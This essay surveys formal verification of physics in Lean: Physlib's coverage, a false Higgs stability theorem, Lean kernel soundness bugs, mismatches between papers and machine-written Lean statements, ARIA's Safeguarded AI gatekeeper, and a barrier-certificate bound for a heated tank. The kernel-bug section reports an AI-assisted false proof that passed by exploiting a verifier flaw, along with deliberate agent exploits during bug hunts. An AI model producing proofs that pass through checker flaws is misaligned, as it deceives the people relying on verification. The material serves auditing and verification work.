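Above $T_{\text{room}}+(u+\delta)/k$ the temperature must fall, so a tank that starts below this value stays below it. With a 400-watt heater, a heat loss of 10 watts per degree and $\delta=50$, the bound is 65 degrees, compared with 60 under the exact law. An engineer can estimate $\delta$ by experiment. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend explicit error bounds for the parts of physics that rest on fits to data, and note that physicists don't usually write them down.

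Li and colleagues state the basic rules of physics in their library as definitions. A definition can't cause a contradiction, but it can make a law true by convention. If "force" is defined as $-kx$, then Hooke's law follows trivially, whether or not it describes real springs.

Li and colleagues also use hypotheses for the 200 textbook and competition problems in their benchmark. One problem seems to describe a body circling at a constant height inside a rough bowl. Its statement assumes the horizontal and vertical force balances. It also assumes formulas for the friction and for the force from the bowl's surface, although both follow from the balances by simple algebra. These extra assumptions are logically harmless, but they spare the solver part of the work and give a reader two more assumptions to check.

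Logos Library, a Lean collection that ranges from quantum mechanics to rotating black holes, has 4,034 proofs and 114 explicit axioms. Physlib keeps axioms out of contributed physics, but its predecessor, PhysLean, defined the SI units by axioms, according to its *TODO list* as of January 2026. Such axioms are much safer than assuming a law of cooling as an axiom. They only pick out an amount to call a second or a metre, and naming a member of a non-empty collection can't produce a contradiction.

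### Physlib

Physlib began as a library for particle physics. *HepLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) presented Lean code for the matrices that describe how quarks change type, the conditions on particle charges that keep a theory consistent, and the Higgs field. The project widened its scope and became PhysLean. In February 2026, *PhysLean moving again* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) announced that the project would join the quantum information library run by Alex Meiburg, to prevent fragmentation. The two merged in March, according to *Quantum Information in Lean*, the page of Meiburg's library. The two halves still share little code.

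Physlib has a reviewed core and a second layer, PhyslibAlpha, for large or AI-written contributions. According to its README, a reviewer looks at each PhyslibAlpha submission once, to check that it is mainstream physics, looks reasonable, has no axioms and is in the right place. If a later change breaks the code, the maintainers record this but don't promise to repair it. A modeller can therefore rely on the core much as on mathlib, but should treat PhyslibAlpha more like a standalone repository.

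Seven people maintain Physlib, compared with about 30 for mathlib. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that Physlib has no counterpart to the Mathlib Initiative, which pays people to review contributions. Reservoir's *Physlib* page lists only two packages that depend on it.

Nobody tries to derive all of physics from one set of principles. Contributors start wherever a physicist would start a paper, and may later derive that starting point from something deeper. The to-do list from January 2026 gives a good idea of what this had produced by then:

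| Field | Begun or in place | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | Undamped oscillator, plane waves | Damped oscillator, most of rigid-body motion |
| Electromagnetism | Electrostatics of an infinite wire | Circular coil carrying a current |
| Relativity | Lorentz group, tensors, simple twin paradox | Twin paradox with gradual acceleration |
| Particle physics | Quark mixing, charge conditions, Higgs potential | Most definitions for grand unified theories |
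| Quantum field theory | Wick's theorem and related algebra | Some small lemmas |
| Quantum mechanics | Systems with finitely many states | Smooth structure on them |
| Condensed matter | Electrons on a chain of atoms | Proof that the energy operator is Hermitian |
| Cosmology | Outline of the Friedmann equations | The expanding spacetime itself |
| Statistical mechanics | Systems at a fixed temperature | Entropy formula for two states |

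Optics and thermodynamics had no open items, but this only shows that nobody had listed any.

Many entries are "informal lemmas", English sentences stored in the Lean files for someone to formalize later. Lean does not check them, and at least one is wrong. For the Hubble parameter $H$, which measures how fast the universe expands, one entry gives $dH/dt=-H^2(1+q)$, where $q$ is the deceleration parameter. The next entry states that $H$ decreases at some time if and only if $q$ is less than $-1$ at some time. But by the formula, $H$ decreases when $q$ is greater than $-1$, so the entry can't be proved as stated.

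### A wrong theorem about the Higgs field

Another item on the list was a set of conditions under which the potential of the two Higgs doublet model has a lower bound, with a citation to a 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, expected this to be routine but found that the 2006 paper's main theorem on the subject is false.

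The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, which is a pair of complex numbers at each point of space and time. A popular extension has two. Their potential energy $V$ must have a lower bound, or the model has no stable state. After a change of variables, $V$ depends on a size $K\ge0$ and a vector $\vec k$ of length at most 1, which one can think of as a direction:

$$V=K\,J_2(\vec k)+K^2J_4(\vec k).$$

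The 2006 paper claimed that $V$ is bounded below if and only if, for every $\vec k$, either $J_4>0$, or $J_4=0$ and $J_2\ge0$. This condition is correct for any single direction, where the minimum is finite and equals $-J_2^2/(4J_4)$ when $J_2<0$. But the minimum may decrease without limit as the direction changes.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2=k_2$ and $J_4=(1-k_1)^2$. It satisfies the condition, since $J_4=0$ forces $k_1=1$, and then $k_2=0$ because the vector has length at most 1. Now take $\vec k=(\cos\theta,-\sin\theta,0)$. The lowest value of $V$ in this direction is

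$$-\frac{\sin^2\theta}{4(1-\cos\theta)^2}=-\tfrac14\cot^2\tfrac\theta2 ,$$

which is about $-100$ for $\theta=0.1$ and $-10{,}000$ for $\theta=0.01$. At $\theta=0$ the energy is simply 0, so a physicist who examines that direction alone sees nothing wrong.

Quantifier order matters here too, as it did in the wave equation proof and the regularity estimates. The condition gives a separate bound for each direction, but stability needs a single bound that holds for all of them. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that $V$ is stable if and only if there is a constant $c\ge0$ such that every $\vec k$ satisfies $J_4\ge0$ and, where $J_2<0$, also $J_2^2\le4cJ_4$.

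The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at $J_4$, so Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work. He is more worried that the error turned up in one of the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalize, which he had picked partly because it seemed unlikely to contain a mistake. We can't estimate from one case how common such errors are, but it makes a very low rate less plausible.

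### Quantum information, fields, relativity and chemistry

Stein's lemma describes how fast evidence accumulates. For example, if thermometer readings follow either $N(60,1)$ or $N(61,1)$, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the first is fixed, the chance of wrongly accepting it falls roughly like $e^{-n/2}$ with $n$ readings. The generalized version in quantum information concerns how fast one can distinguish many copies of a quantum state with some resource, such as entanglement, from every state without it. After a gap was found in the original proof, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati checked a corrected proof in Lean and found further minor imprecisions, as Krippendorf and colleagues report. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which means that sending two quantum states through the same noisy process can't make them easier to tell apart. This inequality had no Lean proof until July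 2026.

Michael Douglas and co-authors used Lean to construct a quantum field, the free massive scalar field in four-dimensional Euclidean spacetime. The construction resembles that of Brownian motion, which is also Gaussian, but the field's values are tempered distributions instead of paths. Its covariance is the inverse of the operator $-\Delta+m^2$, where $m$ is the particle's mass, instead of $\min(s,t)$. They then proved that the field satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a list of properties that a quantum field theory should have. Despite their name, these axioms are theorems about the field in Lean. The experts chose the definitions and the strategy, and coding assistants wrote much of the Lean. Some mathematical results were assumed at first and proved later. The particles of a free field don't interact, so the theory contains no forces.

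Most work on relativity has covered basic principles. Rocq has formalizations of parts of special relativity. In Isabelle's AFP, Mike Stannett and István Németi proved from axioms about observers and light that no observer can travel faster than light. Physlib has contributed a tool for writing tensor equations, described in *Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (Tooby-Smith, 2024). It lets users write the equations as physicists do, with upper and lower indices, and Lean interprets the notation and checks the calculation.

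Chemistry is closer to the laboratory. An earlier paper by the group behind *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* covered thermodynamics, kinematics and the adsorption of gases on surfaces. The simplest adsorption theory, due to Langmuir, says that molecules land on the free part of a surface at rate $k_a p\,(1-\theta)$ and leave at rate $k_d\theta$, where $p$ is the pressure and $\theta$ the fraction covered. When the rates are equal,

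$$\theta=\frac{Kp}{1+Kp},\qquad K=\frac{k_a}{k_d}.$$

Derivations on paper usually leave the assumption $k_d \neq 0$ unstated, but in Lean it has to be explicit. If $k_d = 0$, molecules never leave, so the surface fills up and $\theta = 1$. Lean, however, sets $k_a/0$ to 0, so the formula would give an empty surface.

### The physics that engineers use

Rigid bodies are one area where formal definitions are far ahead of theorems. Modelling a spinning satellite requires its moment of inertia, which is an integral over its mass. Tooby-Smith (2025), in *Moments of inertia tensor*, asked how to formalize a mass distribution so that it covers point masses and thin rods as well as solids. PhysLean adopted a linear map that assigns to each smooth function its integral over the body's mass. The map gives the total mass when applied to the constant 1, and the moment of inertia about the $x$-axis when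 applied to $y^2+z^2$. Tempered distributions would not work because they accept only functions that decay, and the constant 1 does not.

PhysLean's *The solid sphere as a rigid body* states that a sphere's moment of inertia is $\tfrac25mR^2$, but the proof was still missing in January 2026. The laws of motion were 28 informal entries, including Euler's equations, which anyone verifying a satellite's controller would need first. One entry states that no principal moment of inertia exceeds the sum of the other two. Proving it will require the added assumption that no part of the body has negative mass, since representing the mass distribution as a linear map doesn't guarantee this.

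The library had results on particle charges in string theory, but its entry for the damped oscillator, the standard model of a car's suspension, had ten open items, starting with the definition.

For heat transfer, the most relevant work is in HOL Light. *On the Formalization of the Heat Conduction Problem in HOL* (Deniz, Rashid, Hasan and Tahar, 2022) models a slab with the one-dimensional heat equation and verifies the solution that textbooks obtain by separating the variables. The same group later treated the telegrapher's equations, which describe voltage and current along a transmission line, so some formalized work on circuits exists too. Both developments would have to be translated for use in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. PhysLean's to-do list had no entry on heat transfer or circuits.

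Fluids barely appear in Physlib. One contributor's page, *Formalized Proofs in Physics*, mentions first commits on fluid dynamics, but the large Lean proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations are in separate repositories. As of November 2026, there seems to be no substantial library for continuum mechanics, the theory of stress and strain in solids, in any of the three systems. Stress is a tensor, so the index notation should eventually help. But Tooby-Smith implemented it first for the complex tensors of relativity, because they are the hardest case, and left ordinary vectors and matrices for later.

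Reaction kinetics has better coverage, at least for proofs about long-term behaviour. Lean has the convergence theorem for detailed balanced mass-action systems, and Isabelle has the epidemic model, whose equations have the same form as those of a chemical reaction. These were one-off projects, and anyone formalizing a different reaction network would have to start from the general theory of differential equations.

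The imbalance is partly due to who started the work. A particle physicist founded HepLean, and a quantum information group joined later. The available mathematics also contributed. Quark mixing and the conditions on charges need matrices, groups and polynomial equations, which mathlib had in 2024. Heat flow through a tank's wall needs boundary values and surface integrals, which were still missing or incomplete in 2026. Engineers also rely on measured laws, such as the heat loss $k$ or the friction of a bearing, which have no derivation to formalize and must enter as hypotheses with a measured tolerance.

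## What a checked proof establishes, and what machine-written libraries change

Suppose someone proves in Lean that a tank never exceeds 80 degrees. The real tank could still overheat if Lean accepted a faulty proof, if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended, or if the hypotheses assume the wrong heat loss for this tank. A program can check only for the first kind of mistake, and in the summer of 2026 that kind turned out to need more attention than most Lean users had given it.

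### Errors in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

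The bug concerned inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, is a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" appears inside "list of trees". The kernel replaces a nested definition with an equivalent one that has no nesting. If a type had a parameter that none of the listed constructions mentioned, the parameter dropped out of the replacement, and the kernel never properly checked it. An ill-formed term in that position led to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

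De Moura describes this as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory is consistent with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* and showed that the two systems prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Much of analysis can be encoded in such statements.

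The usual protection against programming errors is to recheck a proof with a kernel that someone else wrote. Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel for Lean. nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let through the term that the disproof put there. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

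Lean stores a complete proof term for every theorem, largely so that others can recheck it. But in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Isabelle doesn't need stored proofs, because only a small protected part of the program can create a theorem. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

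The independent checkers did better in the following weeks. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all the errors from the first round. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists more errors. In one, the kernel stored which terms it had found equal, and from $a=b$ and $b=c$ it concluded $a=c$. The logic is correct, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognize equal terms, so its answers depended on the order of earlier tests. An OpenAI agent used this to derive a contradiction in two ways, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted another false proof, which exploited an error in how the kernel decides whether something is a proposition. A second kernel therefore catches many errors but not all. These were deliberate searches for bugs, so they don't quite refute Paulson, whose point was about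 proofs that people had already accepted.

A better remedy is a kernel that is itself proved correct. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, supervised Claude while it wrote one called con-leche. Its correctness theorem states that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof, so the argument is partly circular, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to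 check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. The July bug was only reachable through metaprogramming, meaning code that runs while Lean builds a project and can send the kernel terms that Lean's ordinary input would reject. Someone who writes their own proof about a tank has little to fear from such bugs. Someone who downloads a proof should be more careful, and the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. These checks go beyond the editor's check mark:

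| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | A `sorry` in an earlier lemma, or an added axiom |
| `lean4checker` | A theorem that some code added without sending it through the kernel |
| *Comparator* | A proof whose statement differs from the one the reader wrote down |
| `lake check --paranoid` | A proof that one of several kernels rejects |

None of them is sufficient alone. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the July bug worked even against *Comparator*, which at the time relied on Lean's official kernel by default.

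For a proof that needs a large calculation, Lean can compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer, much as Isabelle did for the Lorenz attractor. `#print axioms` then lists `Lean.trustCompiler`, and outside checkers can't recheck the proof because they don't have Lean's compiler. A modeller who wants an enclosure of a temperature over many hours will be tempted to save time this way, but the result then depends on much more than the kernel.

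### What the statement means

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, explains how to judge such claims in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. One example is a tempting way to state Fermat's theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous because Lean can still accept a proof of it.

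In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. The 13% includes only obvious mismatches, and Buzzard notes that nobody has yet done all the tests for many of the other papers.

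Reading the statement can be a large job too. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside mathlib, compared with 170 lines for Carleson's theorem. Those 5,600 lines include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional ones that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one definition described the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false, because a real simple group would be missing from the list.

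Safety bounds have no such protection. Suppose someone copies the heater's power from the manual as 0.4, in kilowatts, into a model that uses watts. The modeled tank then warms a thousand times too slowly, which makes it easier to prove that the tank stays below 80 degrees. A successful proof is good evidence for the definitions only if most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false.

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the Lean proof, which may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0$ for $x\ge-1$ and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x=0$, where the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean therefore verified a true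 theorem without checking the argument the user had supplied.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. One step solves an equation for a periodic function of two variables. The paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution by the first $m+4$ derivatives of the source $F$, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. To solve the equation, one divides each Fourier coefficient of $F$ by a number that may be as small as a constant times $1/(1+|k|)$, where $k$ is the frequency. This costs one power of frequency, and the $m$ derivatives cost $m$ more. With $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, what remains is

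$$(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}\cdot(1+|k|)\cdot(1+|k|)^m=(1+|k|)^{-3},$$

whose sum over all frequencies in the plane is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that needs the exponent $-4$, hence the extra derivative. A bound on the pressure also differs, and so does the argument for it.

None of this casts doubt on the blowup theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. But anyone reusing an intermediate estimate has to cite the Lean version, which may be weaker than the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but a person can still check whether ten lines about a tank mean what they should.

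### Drift in physics

Physicists use notation that Lean doesn't have, which makes faithful translation harder. For *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026), one physicist spent a month working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to produce Lean versions of 200 university problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. All 200 compile, but a language model used as a judge rated 72% as preserving the logical content of the original.

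Across all the methods, the correlation between whether a statement compiled and whether it was faithful was about zero. Kimina-7B, a small model trained for this kind of translation, produced statements that compiled 51.5% of the time but preserved the logic in only 10.5% of cases. GPT-5.1 without help produced statements that compiled 14.5% of the time and preserved the logic in 76.5% of cases. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the models are a year old and a second judge gave much lower scores.

 

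Meadows and colleagues describe several ways in which meaning drifts. In notational collapse, the Lean version loses distinctions that the physicist's notation makes. In abstraction elevation, it moves to a more abstract level than the original. One example of drift is the replacement of quantum operators by complex numbers. The position $x$ and momentum $p$ of a quantum particle are operators, for which the order of multiplication matters:

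$$xp-px=i\hbar .$$

For complex numbers the left side is always 0, but $\hbar$ is not 0. A theorem that declares $x$ and $p$ to be complex numbers and assumes this equation therefore applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from that assumption.

Small projects overstate their results as well. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the website's claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files prove.

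### Review and reuse

Krippendorf and colleagues describe two reasons to trust a definition. One is authority, meaning that someone other than the author has checked it, as reviewers do for mathlib and Physlib. The other is reuse, since a definition is probably right if many later theorems depend on it and come out as physicists expect.

The faulty kinetic energy $mv^2/3$ shows how reuse works. It is never negative, as it should be, but the energy must also grow at the rate at which the force $F=m\,dv/dt$ does work, which is $Fv$. For the faulty definition,

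$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{mv^2}{3}=\frac{2}{3}\,m\,v\,\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac23\,Fv ,$$

so the proof fails and somebody goes looking for the reason. The contributors to the Lean Brownian motion project did much the same when they proved that their object had the textbook properties.

Krippendorf and colleagues think AI can strengthen the trust that comes from reuse, because it is good at producing such tests. It weakens the trust that comes from authority, because people rarely read code produced in millions of lines. An AI reviewer helps, but they call trusting that reviewer a personal decision. They also warn about theorems named after a physical identity whose proofs only unfold a definition that already contains the identity. Such theorems, like the "reduced cores" in MathFin, are no evidence that the definition is right.

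Whether the assumptions fit the system remains a matter for experiment, though a formal proof helps by listing what the engineer has to measure.

### Proofs by the million lines

Machine-written mathematics grew rapidly in 2026, and Hales lists some milestones. In January Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks. In May a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks in a project called ATLAS. In September Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its models wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. At that rate, the models would take about two days to match the length of mathlib, which people built over nine years. The Mathematics Autoformalization Project, also launched in September, aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

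Tau Ceti is a library built on mathlib. AI systems write its code, and people write its roadmaps and review criteria. By October it had over 3 million lines, more than mathlib.

Largely machine-written formalizations already exist in analysis, probability and physics, including OpenAI's results on fluids, the concentration bounds in *AI4SLT* and the free quantum field. In a comment on the Fermat proof, quoted in a discussion thread that jlebar (2026) started, Buzzard lists harmonic analysis among the subjects the proof covers and calls such code "robust enough to be built upon".

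There is a good case that formal coverage will soon take little effort. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check that a formalized paper states the right theorems. Lukas Liehr, a collaborator of Taylor's, had no experience with Lean before March and has since produced several million lines. David Muñoz-Lahoz put the core theory of Banach lattices, which are complete normed spaces with a compatible order, into a reusable library within two months. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that it used to be hard to justify formalizing a mechanics problem that nobody might ever use again, and that many more problems are now worth the effort. On this view, Physlib's missing definitions for the damped oscillator and many other gaps in engineering physics could be filled quickly.

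The reply is that proofs are no longer scarce. Krippendorf and colleagues find AI noticeably weaker at choosing definitions and designing libraries than at proving stated theorems. AI puts results in the wrong place, proves lemmas the library already has, and can write proofs much longer than necessary. Pruning cut Math Inc.'s formalization of sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Length also affects checking. One repository has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to that size.

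For someone modelling a tank, the worst effect is that separate projects don't fit together, as with the independent versions of Sobolev spaces. AI eases this problem, because proving that two definitions agree is the kind of precise, local task it does best. Connecting four versions of a space takes only three such proofs if one version serves as the common reference, but six if every pair is connected directly. Somebody still has to choose the reference version and keep the connecting proofs working with each monthly release of Lean. Where two definitions differ in meaning, for example because one covers only the whole of space and the other covers bounded regions, no proof can make them interchangeable.

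The evidence on library design is also changing. Taylor reports that the quality of machine-written code improved dramatically between February and November. Axiom's classification theorem is part of Tau Ceti, and the file that states it imports over 250,000 lines of that library. AI systems can therefore already build on one another's definitions in a library of this size. This doesn't yet show that a physicist could find the right definition there or trust it without reading it.

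However, people read no faster than before, and reviewers may become harder to find. Reviewers used to earn recognition mainly for the results they formalized themselves, and AI has made such results easy to produce. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore want the field to give credit for reviewing and maintenance. They also note that if AI does all the formalizing, few newcomers will develop the judgment needed to review.

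## How far the libraries are from a verified model of a physical system

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to predict what an AI system's output would lead to, in enough detail to state the safety specification. The model doesn't have to be complete, so a model of the tank can leave out the molecules. They say it should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate these effects conservatively, which means allowing for at least everything that could really happen. If a heater delivers between 380 and 410 watts, a model that allows any power from 350 to 450 watts is an over-approximation. A temperature limit proved in that model also holds for the real heater, but one proved by assuming exactly 400 watts may not.

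The framework calls uncertainty Bayesian if it comes with probabilities and Knightian if it doesn't. Uncertainty about draughts is Bayesian if someone has measured how often they occur. If nobody knows how often workers leave the lid open, the model should allow both an open and a closed lid, and the proof should cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general. An accurate model of it would itself be a general AI, and probably unreadable, but a set of possible behaviours can be simple.

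Over-approximation also connects detailed models to simple ones. Suppose a detailed model has separate temperatures for the tank's core and outer layer, while the simple model has only their average. If the average is 60 degrees in a 20-degree room, both parts may be at 60, or the outer layer may be at 50 and the core at 70. The tank loses heat through its outer layer, so in the second case it loses heat at only three quarters of the rate. The simple model is a sound abstraction only if it allows both rates and, in general, everything the detailed model could do next from any state with that average.

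### What ARIA asked for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million behind a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out plans for a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*. AI systems would help people write a model of the environment, then search for a proof that an autonomous controller is safe in it. A verified program would check the proof, and nobody would deploy the controller without a checked proof. The proof would have to bound the probability of an unsafe run for every starting condition in an infinite family.

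The call for theory proposals that followed in April, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), listed what a modelling language should be able to express, including ordinary, partial and stochastic differential equations, partial differential equations with noise, processes with jumps, and hybrid systems that switch at random. The list also included credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions that combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Applicants had to define their problems by criteria that one could in principle write in a proof assistant such as Lean. But ARIA wanted a new language with its own proof checker rather than an extension of an existing library.

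The plan required only that the possible states of a system form a σ-compact space, which is one that countably many compact sets cover. The real numbers qualify because the intervals from $-n$ to $n$ cover them. The temperature fields in $L^2$ don't qualify if distance is measured by the $L^2$ norm, but they do in the weak topology, where two fields are close if they have nearly the same averages against finitely many chosen functions. The drawback is that the $L^2$ norm isn't continuous in the weak topology.

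On 28 November 2025 ARIA changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones. The toolkit would now serve software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems by software. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA wanted results sooner, and feedback is faster in information technology.

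*Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis, is by the new director, Ammann, and dates from May 2026. It moves £18 million from machine learning to tools and keeps the earlier mathematical aims, including σ-compact state spaces, mixtures of discrete and continuous dynamics, and both kinds of uncertainty. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and physical systems follow as the tools mature. For climate or ecological models, Ammann suggests the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency. By September, the only rolling call for funding was for cybersecurity, though a project on supermartingale certificates was still active.

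ARIA's nearest goal, verifying a firewall, no longer depends on the gaps in formalized stochastic calculus because it doesn't require Brownian motion. Those gaps are still an obstacle to verifying a heated tank.

### A safety claim for a small tank

Take a small tank that responds within minutes, and let $Y$ be the difference between its temperature and the intended one. Suppose

$$dY=-k\,Y\,dt+\sigma\,dB,\qquad Y(0)=0,$$

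with $k=0.1$ per minute and $\sigma=0.5$ kelvin per square root of a minute. The specification is that $|Y|$ should not reach $L=8$ kelvin within $T=60$ minutes, and we want a bound on the probability that it does.

The proof needs a function of the temperature that is large in the unsafe region and grows slowly on average. A good choice is $V=\exp(kY^2/\sigma^2)$, which is $\exp(0.4\,Y^2)$ here. The average growth rate of $V$ is its generator,

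$$-kY\,V'+\tfrac12\sigma^2V''=\Big(-\frac{2k^2Y^2}{\sigma^2}+k+\frac{2k^2Y^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)V=kV .$$

So $e^{-kt}V$ has no drift, and since it can't be negative, it is a supermartingale. It starts at 1. If $|Y|$ reaches $L$ before time $T$, this process is then at least $\exp(kL^2/\sigma^2-kT)$. A non-negative supermartingale reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most its starting value divided by $\lambda$, so

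$$P\Big(\max_{t\le T}|Y_t|\ge L\Big)\le \exp\Big(kT-\frac{kL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)=e^{6-25.6},$$

or about 3 in a billion. A standard approximation for rare excursions puts the true probability at roughly 2 in 10 billion, so the bound is about 15 times too large.

The same argument with $Y^2$ instead of $V$ is easier. The process $Y^2+\sigma^2(T-t)$ has drift $-2kY^2$, which is never positive, so it is a supermartingale that starts at $\sigma^2T$. This gives a bound of $\sigma^2T/L^2$, or 0.23, which is correct but useless to an engineer.

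Control theorists call functions like $V$ barrier certificates. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains why they work for systems with discrete time steps. One could compute the exact probability of an accident backwards from the final step, and a certificate bounds the exact value from above at every step. In continuous time, the pen-and-paper theory already covers more than the tank requires. For example, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) is about systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states.

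AI can already help find certificates. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose them, then checks their conditions with Lean or with solvers that search for a counterexample or prove that none exists. One solver, dReal, sometimes finds only an approximate counterexample, which leaves the question open. Once the conditions hold, a general theorem gives the safety property. For the tank, the condition is the generator calculation above, which Lean can check as an algebraic identity after dividing by $V$. Proving the general theorem requires stochastic calculus, but one proof covers every certificate.

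### What a Lean proof would use

The theorem could look like this, where `IsTank` stands for the hypotheses that `B` is a Brownian motion and that `Y` has continuous paths and solves the equation:

```
theorem tank_safe (hY : IsTank Y B P) :
    P {ω | ∃ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 60, 8 ≤ |Y t ω|}
      ≤ ENNReal.ofReal (Real.exp (-19.6))
```

As with the spike process, it matters that `∃ t` is inside the event. The probability of being 8 kelvin off at any given moment is below 1 in a trillion, but the probability of being that far off at some moment is a few hundred times larger.

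The theorem would be vacuously true if no process satisfied `IsTank`. With these constants, MathFin's general existence theorem provides continuous paths only for runs shorter than 10 minutes. To show that such a process exists for a 60-minute run, someone would have to prove that the explicit formula solves the equation.

The argument also needs a general Itô formula, because the derivatives of $V$ grow too fast for all but the most general of MathFin's versions. MathFin's product rule handles the factor $e^{-kt}$. A modeller with only a more restrictive formula could be left with a bound of 0.23.

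Even with the right formula, the stochastic integral is at first known only to be a local martingale, because the mean square of its integrand, $\sigma e^{-kt}V'(Y)$, is infinite after about 3.5 minutes. The simplest fix is to stop the process when $|Y|$ reaches 8. Until then $V$ is at most $e^{25.6}$, so the integrand is bounded and the stopped integral is a true martingale. Since the paths are continuous, this doesn't require the unfinished début theorem.

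For this particular tank, one can even avoid stochastic integrals. The process

$$Y_t=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2k}}\;e^{-kt}\;W_{e^{2kt}-1},$$

where $W$ is a Brownian motion, has the same law as the solution. Over a time step of length $h$, a Gaussian integral shows that the conditional mean of $V$ grows by exactly the factor $e^{kh}$. So $e^{-kt}V$ is a martingale on any grid of times, and mathlib's maximal inequality for discrete steps gives the bound of 3 in a billion for every grid, however fine. Continuity of the paths extends it to all times. This route needs only mathlib and the BrownianMotion package, and if one cares only about the temperature at whole minutes, mathlib alone is enough. But the theorem would then be about a formula, and someone would still have to show that the formula describes a tank that obeys the equation.

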